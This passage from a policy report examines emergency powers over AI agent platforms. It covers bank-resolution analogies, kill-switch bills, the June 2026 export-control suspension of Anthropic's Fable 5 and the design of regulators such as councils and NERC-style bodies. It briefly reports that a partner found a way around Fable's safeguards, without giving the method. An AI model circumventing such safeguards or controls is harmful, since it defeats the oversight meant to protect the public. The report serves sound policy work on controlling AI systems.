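Swiss authorities departed further from their plan for Credit Suisse. After the bank's shares plunged on 15 March 2023, they had four days before markets reopened on 20 March. The resolution plan was ready, but they arranged a takeover by UBS instead because the finance minister feared that using the plan would set off an international crisis. The government used emergency powers to deny both banks' shareholders a vote. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares while the regulator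 wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds.

Planning still helped in both cases, because officials already knew how the banks worked and which parts mattered most. But a supervisor for AI agents should expect a real emergency to differ from the one it planned for, and prepare several measures that it can combine.

### What carries over to an agent platform

The transfer step has the clearest equivalents on an agent platform. The table lists measures from the narrowest to the broadest.

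| Measure | What it stops | What must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a tool | One kind of action, such as sending payments | A separate switch for each tool |
| Revoke credentials | The agents' access to outside systems | A record of which agents hold which passwords and keys |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that arrived with an update | A stored version that still works with today's tools |
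| Move customers to a substitute | Dependence on the failed provider | Spare capacity, and instructions tested on the other model |
| Suspend the platform | Everything the agents do | Staff who can do urgent work by hand |

The company should preserve its logs before it takes any of these steps, because a shutdown or a change of version can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Revoking credentials has the advantage that the bank or hospital that issued them can usually do it itself, even if the platform refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its agents.

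Nagaraj and Lee point out that such measures are not interchangeable. For example, extra staff to review agents' decisions cannot make a deleted database recoverable. A platform's living will would therefore need to show which measure works against which failure. It would also need to list the essential functions that depend on the platform, name the person who can operate each switch at any hour, and state how long customers need to move off the platform.

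The trigger would also have to change, because a test based on danger of default would miss a profitable platform whose agents are causing severe disruption. Legislators could set one trigger for such disruption and another for a provider that is about to stop serving customers.

Bail-in, the most powerful tool in bank resolution, has no equivalent for AI agent platforms. Suppose a bank has assets of €92 billion and debts of €95 billion. If the authority turns €10 billion of the bank's bonds into shares, its debts fall to €85 billion and it has €7 billion of capital again. Nobody has paid in any money, and the same staff and computers can serve customers on Monday. Changing who owns an AI agent platform, or what it owes and to whom, would not repair a faulty model.

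A platform may also be harder to replace than a bank. Santander could take over Popular's accounts because a deposit is much the same at any bank, but a platform's customer may have spent months adapting its agents to one model. The substitute may lack capacity, like the backup supplier that 200 banks had all chosen. A rival with 30% of the market would need more than three times its usual capacity to take on the other 70%. Agents also keep running through the weekend, so officials would not have that break in which to arrange a sale.

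Keeping a bankrupt platform running is easier, since its software still works and it mainly needs money for computing and staff. Britain did something similar when the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021. A court appointed special administrators, the government lent them money, and about 1.5 million households kept their supply until another company took over their accounts 13 months later. An agent supervisor could use the same arrangement if legislators decided in advance who would pay.

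### A shutdown that does more harm than the fault

Suppose that 1,000 pharmacies use one platform's agents to process repeat prescriptions for a total of 10,000 patients an hour over a 10-hour day. The agents use a tool that adjusts the dose in a tenth of cases. After an update, one in five of those adjustments is wrong, so 200 patients an hour receive the wrong dose. If the agents stop, the pharmacists can process a total of 3,000 prescriptions an hour by hand.

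Suppose also that one in 20 patients who receive the wrong dose needs hospital treatment, as does one in 100 who receive no medicine that day. All these numbers are invented. The table compares four responses.

| Response | Wrong doses | Patients without medicine that day | Hospital cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Shut down after one hour, for the rest of the day | 200 | 63,000 | 640 |
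| Remove the dose tool after three hours | 600 | 0 | 30 |
| Shut down after one hour, restore the earlier version after three | 200 | 0 | 10 |

The day-long shutdown puts more than six times as many people in hospital as doing nothing. Removing the tool is much better, even though finding the fault takes two hours longer, because pharmacists can easily handle the 1,000 adjustments an hour that the agents no longer make.

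The outcome in the last row is better still. The full stop delays 14,000 prescriptions, but the agents can clear them by evening if the platform can run 20% faster than usual. So a full stop can be the right first step if the platform can safely end it within hours. Without a working earlier version, the same order would lead to the outcome in the second row.

A long shutdown can still be justified when no narrower measure works. With these numbers, it does less harm than leaving the agents running if they get more than 14% of all prescriptions wrong. A supervisor would need to know how many patients depend on the platform and how much work pharmacists could do by hand to make that comparison, so a living will should record both.

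### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government used export controls to impose an emergency suspension on an AI model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

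At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block the two models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

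The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein relays the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks linked the technique to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It had received no written details of the government's concern.

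The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered foreign nationals from every country but cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

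The larger question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, but it could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

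The suspension affected people and software differently. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to another Anthropic model, such as Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable ended in an error, and requests to Fable from other companies' software failed. An agent built on Fable would therefore have stopped working unless its owner had arranged a fallback. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools and workflows for hidden connections to the models, including in their fallback settings.

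CEPA, a policy institute, criticised the lack of warning or a transition period and argued that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems. Lawfare described a loss of trust among users worldwide that would be hard to reverse. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model with frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Yet this was a fairly easy test of a sudden suspension, because Fable had been available to customers for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. The same order a year later might have stopped many more essential services.

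On 26 June the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models and dates Fable's return to 30 June, while IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* dates it to 1 July.

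Almost every step used in bank resolution was missing. No published test defined the trigger, one department sent the order, and no court had to approve it. Anthropic moved its own users to another model, but nobody had planned how other companies' agents would switch. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) observes that informal negotiation ended the restrictions. Rasser's main criticism is that the government had no proportionate remedies between doing nothing and shutting the models down. For example, it could not require Anthropic to restrict only Fable's work on software flaws.

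### A bill with graduated measures

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, would create a power specifically for AI. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

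After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order action proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users and confirm its compliance, which the government would then verify before reporting to Congress. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for defying a shutdown order as $20 million a day. Eighteen days of defiance could cost $360 million, which would be ruinous for a company just above the bill's $500 million revenue threshold but affordable for the largest developers.

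Unlike the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the bill could reach a platform that runs agents on other companies' models, if the platform earned enough from them. But like the AI Act, it makes an exception for testing, by excluding events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the Hugging Face attack was not a covered incident, although the government could have replied that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which agents on the open internet had left.

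The bill also concentrates on stopping harm. The Secretary would consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill provides no administrator or money to keep a bankrupt platform running. Other proposals are similar. Thomas, for example, would let a government agency suspend a model already in use after a major violation, with a right of appeal. The European Commission can already restrict or recall general-purpose models under the AI Act, but that power does not keep a failed provider's service running either.

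### False alarms, abuse and delay

A supervisor that can suspend a platform will sometimes suspend a safe one. Suppose automatic monitors watch 200 platforms, and each platform has a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm on any day. The supervisor would then receive 73 false alarms a year on average. If two real emergencies also occur, about 97% of alarms are false, even if the monitors catch both emergencies. The supervisor should therefore respond first with a measure that does little damage if the alarm is false, such as holding large payments for 10 minutes.

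The shutdown mechanism creates its own danger, an objection that the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* makes in its title. An attacker who gained control of a central switch could stop every hospital and bank that relied on the platform. Keeping the switches at separate companies and requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce that risk but slow the response somewhat.

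Officials can also misuse the power. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the order came while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Because the order was a secret letter with no published standard, outsiders had little way to check whether the government acted out of hostility. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

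The approvals Title II requires make abuse harder, but collecting them takes time. If 10,000 agents each act once every 10 seconds, they will take more than 86 million actions in the 24 hours that the court has to rule. Legislators could instead let an agent supervisor act first and seek approval later. One senior official could restrict a tool for up to six hours, the supervisor's board would have to approve anything longer, and a court would have to approve a full suspension beyond three days. Each order would expire unless the next body renewed it, so the supervisor would have to keep justifying it. No existing law contains this scheme, and the time limits are illustrative.

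Even six minutes may be too slow for some failures. Nagaraj and Lee observe that a kill switch helps only if detection is fast enough. US stock exchanges agree on triggers beforehand. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops automatically for 15 minutes. An agent platform could likewise pause payments automatically when their number or size jumped far above normal. The supervisor would approve and test the trigger in advance, then decide what should happen after the pause. A pause would still come too late for irreversible actions, which have to be prevented.

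Slower powers would still be useful because some emergencies develop over days or weeks. For example, two weeks passed between OpenAI's June alert and the Hugging Face intrusion.

Finally, somebody has to pay when a suspension turns out to be wrong. The Key Attributes recommend protecting officials from lawsuits over actions taken in good faith, and compensating people for wrongful action instead of having courts undo it. Courts can still disrupt a resolution long afterwards. In October 2025, more than two and a half years after the takeover of Credit Suisse, a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no sufficient legal basis for writing off the bank's bonds. The regulator appealed.

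An AI company could also win its case too late, after its customers had moved to a rival. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the request would count as refused if it got no answer within another five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court. But the bill provides no compensation for a wrongful order and does not protect the company from its customers' claims. If the state paid for proven losses, officials would have a reason to choose the narrowest measure that worked, but fear of the cost might make them hesitate in a real emergency. Paying compensation from a fund that all large platforms contribute to would ease that pressure and spread the cost of mistakes among the firms that benefit when the supervisor acts in time.

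## A council of regulators or a dedicated agency

Legislators could give the powers described so far to a council made up of the heads of existing authorities, or to a dedicated agency with its own head and staff. A council can draw on its members' legal powers and their knowledge of banks, hospitals or power grids, but it usually can't act until enough of them agree. An agency has one purpose and one chain of command, but before it can act, a legislature has to create it, its managers have to hire people whom AI companies also want, and it has to agree with existing authorities on who does what.

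Setting up a dedicated agency can take years. Congress created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010 by combining powers that seven agencies had held. The Bureau took over those powers a year later and got its first director in January 2012, but the Senate didn't confirm him until July 2013. The Bureau could take experienced staff from the older agencies, but an agency for AI agents would find few people in government who had done the work.

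### How councils of financial regulators have performed

In *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Saguato (2022) blames the Council's uneven record on "architectural vulnerabilities", above all its exposure to elections. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, so how active it is depends on who is president. Saguato divides its history into four stages: full engagement until 2012, a second Obama term with a divided Congress, reassessment under Trump from 2017, and re-evaluation under Biden from 2021. Critics accused the Council of overreach or neglect, depending on how active it was. The Council's later reversals over designation fit his account.

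Because the Council cannot regulate companies itself, it relies heavily on the Federal Reserve, which Saguato calls the "regulator of last resort". He suggests that Congress either make the Fed's chair co-chair of the Council alongside the Treasury Secretary or give the Council's work to a new systemic risk council inside the Fed.

Saguato acknowledges another reading, in which Congress meant the Council to be political so that voters could influence how far it intervenes. Applying his remedies to AI agents is a harder problem, because both depend on the Fed, a strong institution that already supervises banks and employs many specialists, and no government has an equivalent for AI agents.

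The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reached similar conclusions about the Council's powers. In 2012 it found that the Council lacked a systematic way to identify new threats and urged it to be more open about its decisions. In 2016 it warned that the Council might lack the authority to respond to some systemic risks, and suggested that Congress consider aligning the Council's powers with its mission.

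The best comparative evidence comes from a 2019 paper by the economists Rochelle Edge of the Federal Reserve Board and Nellie Liang, then at the Brookings Institution. They examined arrangements for financial stability in 58 countries, many of which had created committees of regulators after the 2008 crisis. They compared the committees' design using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups cases with similar features. Only about a quarter of the committees had good mechanisms for taking action.

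In a second paper, Edge and Liang studied whether the design of a country's committee affects whether the country uses the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that authorities can require banks to build up in good times and release in bad ones. Countries were more likely to use the buffer if their committee had stronger governance and fewer member agencies, and more likely still if the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly.

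These correlations may not be causal, since a government that worries about financial crises may both build a strong committee and use the buffer. Still, the result on the number of members is a problem for proposals to create a council for AI agents. A financial committee can manage with a central bank, a finance ministry and two or three regulators. A council that covered payments, medicines, electricity and transport would need many more members, and they would have less in common.

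### A committee that can give orders

The UK took a different approach in 2013 with the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). It has 13 members: the Bank's Governor, four deputy governors and one other senior Bank official, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, five outside experts appointed by the Chancellor, and a non-voting Treasury representative. Eleven of the 12 voting members therefore either work for the Bank or have no agency's interests to defend.

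The FPC has three ways to act:

- It sets the countercyclical buffer itself.
- It can direct the two main financial regulators to use particular tools, such as limits on mortgages, once Parliament has approved those tools.
- It can make recommendations to anyone. The two regulators must comply or explain.

In December 2019 the FPC decided to raise the buffer from 1% to 2% over the following year. On 11 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it announced an immediate cut to zero. Even its recommendations can work quickly. In June 2014 it recommended a limit on mortgages worth at least 4.5 times the borrower's income, and the rule took effect that October, whereas Austria took years to act on the ESRB's warning.

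The committee is weaker when risks extend beyond its members' authority. In September 2022, UK government bond prices fell, forcing pension schemes that had borrowed against the bonds to sell them. These sales pushed prices down further until the Bank began buying. The FPC had examined the risk from such borrowing in 2018, but it couldn't direct the Pensions Regulator, and many of the funds involved were based in Ireland and Luxembourg.

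A similar committee could deal with some failures that no sector regulator would tackle alone. For example, it could direct a medicines regulator to impose the limit on hospitals' orders suggested earlier for the drug-ordering loop. But like FSOC, it would have no power over a model developer unless one of its member authorities already did.

### Which US body could hold the role

Thomas compares the US candidates for a related job, supervising an industry-run body that would write rules for frontier developers. He chooses by expertise and fit rather than formal independence, which he thinks is now a poor reason to prefer one agency because the president can remove agency heads. The table lists his objections. The last column adds a test he did not apply, giving this report's own assessment of whether the body could already act on a failure shared by agents in different industries.

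| Candidate | In its favour | Thomas's objection | Gap for a systemic supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged FSOC | Already studies risk across firms | Multi-agency committees have been cumbersome | No members from medicine, energy or transport |
| SEC | Unmatched experience of overseeing industry-run bodies | Lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats | Authority limited to securities markets |
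| FTC | Can sue many kinds of company for unfair or deceptive practices | Political baggage and an entrenched culture | Acts mainly case by case, and cannot sue banks |
| Commerce Department | Hosts the federal AI testing centre | Leans towards industry | Little authority over firms that use agents |
| Energy Department | Runs national laboratories | No regulatory culture, and sees everything in terms of energy | Little view of agents outside the energy sector |
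| New agency | No inherited culture | Hardest to pass, and could take years to build | No staff, data or working relationships at first |

Thomas also rules out the Treasury because it is too far removed from the technology. He chooses Commerce because its testing centre has the core expertise, a view he shares with OpenAI. He would separate the centre's evaluation work from Commerce's standards institute and build the supervisor around that work. He answers the objection that Commerce promotes business by arguing that any supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power, whichever department houses it.

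Others disagree with him on several of these bodies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy in their 2025 bill for compulsory testing of advanced models. The two senators were pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The FTC has begun to act on its own authority. It prepared for legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News.

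Thomas's case for Commerce is strongest on whether a model is dangerous. Testing a model does not reveal how many pharmacies depend on it or how many prescriptions they could process by hand. People at other agencies have that information. Thomas dismisses councils in a single sentence without evidence, though Edge and Liang's results give him some support. A Commerce supervisor would still need a way to get answers from the other agencies and make them act.

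### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has created something closer to a council, the Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced on 4 October 2026. Its four named leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it; FTC chair Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to it.

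The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". By early December, neither the Force nor the advisers appeared to have published their findings.

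On 12 November the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it as a group of advisers. On 3 December officials met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the companies agreed to do:

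- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December
- adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027
- aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date

Outsiders can check whether companies meet these dates, but a company that missed one would break only a voluntary promise. Trump created the Force by announcement, and it appears to have no legal power to demand information, write rules or suspend a platform. Some members have such powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency, for instance, can sue a company, but nothing suggests that the other members could make it do so. When Trump named the leaders, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew what authority the new role would have, or whether it would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

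The Force's leadership also leaves large gaps, because none of the four runs an agency that regulates hospitals, medicines or the power grid. A Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November to work with Clayton, does not fill these gaps. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as hostile states, international criminals and fraudsters, so a platform that failed because of an honest mistake would fall outside that list.

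### Proposals in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January. Existing proposals differ on which body should have power over AI.

| Proposal | Body | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
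| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department and National Security Agency | Write rules and review models before release |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A new board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA | Investigate major cyber incidents and recommend changes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Protect the public from AI risks, with advanced development paused until the agency exists |

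Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed that includes an independent AI safety agency. Another idea is to license AI firms through a federal charter, as the government does with national banks.

The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension. A developer could generally release the model only after following the National Security Agency's recommendations, but according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed reviewer would therefore approve models by default. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board in the ROOT CAUSE Act would need a majority vote to open an investigation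 and would have no enforcement power. The lack of enforcement power could suit a body whose main job is to learn what happened, since companies may speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them.

The chances of any of these becoming law soon are modest. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings will come first and that comprehensive legislation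 may have to wait unless a major incident occurs.

The FRONTIER Act had the broadest early support of any of the bills, but its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, wants to rewrite it so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Trahan had published a summary of her version but no bill text.

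Congress has a coordination problem of its own. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The same committees would have to agree to a new agency that takes powers from the departments they oversee. Expanding an existing body is easier, and a House committee has already backed a modest step in that direction, Obernolte's bill to put the testing centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

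### The proposal for a single UK regulator

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers have preferred to let existing regulators oversee most AI in their own fields. The government's update on AI, published a week before the committee's call, listed no bill on frontier models.

The committee started from severe risks to human rights, so its regulator would presumably deal with discrimination, privacy and much else. It could also watch for shared failures, but it would receive far more complaints about individual harms, and staff may come to leave stability for when they have time. Legislators could reduce this problem by making a separate committee inside the regulator responsible for stability, much as Parliament placed the FPC inside the Bank of England. A single AI regulator would still need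 the financial and medicines regulators, who know what happens when a bank or pharmacy loses its agents.

### Letting a council act when its members do not

A hybrid would keep the sector regulators on a council but give the council its own staff and data. Its analysts would work for the council's director, so they could investigate a platform even if no member wanted to lead the investigation. It is harder to decide what happens when the analysts find a problem and the responsible member does nothing.

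US banking law already has a default power for this situation. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can recommend that a bank's main regulator take enforcement action. If the regulator has neither acted nor offered an adequate plan after 60 days, the FDIC can take the action itself, provided it finds certain dangers, such as a risk to the deposit insurance fund. Thomas proposes a similar power for an AI supervisor, which could ask the industry body for a rule by a legal deadline and write one itself if the response was inadequate. He thinks the threat would often be enough, because the industry would rather write the rule itself.

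A council for AI agents could use the same mechanism with much shorter deadlines. If a medicines regulator did not respond to a dangerous fault in pharmacies' agents within, say, six hours, the council's director could restrict the faulty tool.

Voting rules can also favour action. Suppose a council has ten members who decide independently, and each has a 70% chance of supporting a measure and otherwise objects. The voting rule then has a large effect on the outcome.

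| Rule | Chance that the council acts |
|---|---|
| All ten members must agree | 3% |
| Seven must agree | 65% |
| Six must agree | 85% |
| The measure takes effect unless six object | 95% |

Real members influence each other and often share a political loyalty, so the gaps would be smaller in practice. The EU has used the last kind of rule since 2011. If the European Commission recommends fining a eurozone country for breaking the budget rules, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. But a default in favour of action does little if whoever has to start the process is reluctant. When Spain and Portugal broke the rules in 2016, the Commission recommended cancelling their fines.

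Default powers can also override a member who has good reasons for waiting. In the pharmacy example, a medicines regulator would have been right to refuse a day-long shutdown. The council should accept a different measure, as FSOC can, if the member can show that it would protect people equally well. The director would have to judge this within hours, and would need staff who understood both the agents and the pharmacies.

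## Industry-run regulators under government supervision

Legislators could let an industry write and enforce its own rules through a self-regulatory organization, a private body whose decisions a public agency approves or rejects. Unlike a trade association, this body can enforce its rules against companies that disagree with them. The debate about AI focuses mostly on two American examples, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules for the power grid, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for securities brokers. NERC is the closer match for systemic risk because its purpose is to stop failures from spreading between companies, but most of the AI proposals are modeled on FINRA.

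### From voluntary rules to binding ones

Electric utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a 1965 blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern US and Canada. For almost four decades, companies could ignore its rules without penalty.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had already failed, so its operators did not realise what was happening. The regional coordinator also lacked current data. The final cascade took about seven minutes and left around 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power. Estimates of US losses range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

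A joint US-Canadian inquiry found that FirstEnergy and the coordinator had broken several of NERC's rules, and its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. Congress did so in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to enforce them in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. That was nearly four years after the blackout, even though NERC had decades of rules to work from. An equivalent body for AI agents would have to write most of its rules from scratch.

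### How a standard becomes law

A NERC standard goes through six steps:

1. **Request.** Anyone can ask for a new standard. FERC can also order NERC to write one on a specific matter.
2. **Drafting.** A team made up mostly of industry engineers writes a draft, which NERC publishes for comment.
3. **Ballot.** Voters belong to ten groups, including transmission owners, power generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. Approval takes a two-thirds majority, weighted by group.
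4. **Adoption.** NERC's board votes on the standard. Apart from the chief executive, its members must be independent of the industry.
5. **Federal decision.** FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text.
6. **Enforcement.** Six regional bodies audit companies and propose penalties, which NERC and then FERC can review. The maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

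The weighting limits the power of any one group. Generators, for example, cannot veto a popular rule, but they can defeat one that has only moderate support. Suppose all ten groups have equal weight and 90% of generators oppose a rule. If 75% of voters in each of the other groups support it, it passes with 68.5%. If only 70% do, it fails with 64%.

In 2010, FERC noticed that the industry could also vote down a standard FERC had ordered. It told NERC to change its procedures, and NERC's board gained a special power to act when a ballot blocks such a standard.

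Penalties can be large. Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a blackout in Florida the year before.

Companies called reliability coordinators run the power grid from hour to hour, each watching a large region from a control room. A coordinator can order a utility to change its power flows or cut off customers, and the utility must obey unless the order is unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. These orders take minutes and need no government approval.

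NERC also runs a centre through which utilities share information about physical and cyber threats. It separates the centre's staff from its enforcement staff so that a company can report an attack without handing evidence to its auditors. Once FERC approves the budget, electricity users pay for NERC through their suppliers, in proportion to consumption. NERC's own budget, roughly $120 million in 2025, costs a typical household less than 50 cents a year.

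### Thirteen years to a cold-weather rule

NERC's record on cold weather shows how slowly this system can respond to a known danger. In February 2011, freezing weather disabled power plants across Texas and the Southwest. Investigators from FERC and NERC noted that Texas regulators had recommended better winter protection after a similar freeze in 1989, and that many plant owners had not followed the advice. NERC responded with another voluntary guideline.

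| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Freeze in Texas and the Southwest | Rolling blackouts for 3.2 million customers in Texas alone |
| July 2019 | Inquiry into a 2018 cold spell | FERC and NERC staff recommend a mandatory standard |
| February 2021 | Winter Storm Uri | More than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lose power; the state counts 246 deaths |
| December 2022 | Winter Storm Elliott | Grid operators in the Southeast order blackouts |
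| April 2023 | First mandatory standard takes effect | Plant owners must have winter plans and train staff |
| October 2024 | Second standard takes effect | Plants must be able to run at a defined extreme temperature, or have a plan to fix the problem or a valid exemption |

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic losses from the 2021 storm at between $80 billion and $130 billion. The emergency system worked much better than the rule-making. American grids run at 60 cycles per second. The Texas grid stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, and if it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected to protect themselves. The Texas grid operator, which is also the region's reliability coordinator, prevented a total collapse by ordering utilities to cut off customers.

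Power plant owners pay for winter protection, but their customers suffer most of the harm when plants freeze. The owners therefore have a reason to prefer voluntary guidelines, and they help draft the standards and vote on them. When FERC approved the second standard in February 2023, it objected that owners could excuse themselves by citing vaguely defined technical, commercial or operational constraints. NERC revised the exemption, FERC asked for further changes in 2024, and a third version took effect in October 2025.

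FERC shares the blame for the delay, because it could have ordered a standard in 2011. Texas's utility regulator adopted a binding winter rule in October 2021, eight months after the storm. A regulator that writes rules itself can therefore be faster than an industry ballot, although Texas's regulator also waited for a disaster.

### Where the grid differs from AI agents

Engineers understand the physics of a grid well enough to calculate what will happen if a particular line fails, but nobody can yet do this for a population of agents. NERC also keeps a register of the companies it oversees, and a new power plant takes years to build, whereas a firm can start 1,000 agents in an afternoon without telling anyone. Finally, utilities agree that a grid has failed when frequency leaves its safe range or customers lose power. Agents' failures can't all be measured in the same unit, since they could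 include both a wrong dose and a late invoice, so legislators would have to set separate limits for each essential function.

The grid has had at least one failure that closely resembles a shared fault in an AI model. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused short circuits on power lines, and solar farms disconnected about 1,200 megawatts of generation. Many of their inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, had misread the disturbance as a dangerous drop in frequency and disconnected to protect themselves, as their settings required. Engineers understood the fault within a year, and NERC issued an alert in 2017, but a binding standard took almost nine years. Industry voters rejected early drafts, NERC's board used its special power for the first time in August 2024, and FERC approved the standard in July 2025.

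An AI body could copy NERC's coordinators before NERC's ballots. For example, a coordinator for agents that approve payments could watch failure rates at every large bank and tell a platform to pause one tool. This idea is an inference from how the grid is run, not an existing proposal. It would need live data that nobody yet collects.

### Four proposals for an AI version of FINRA

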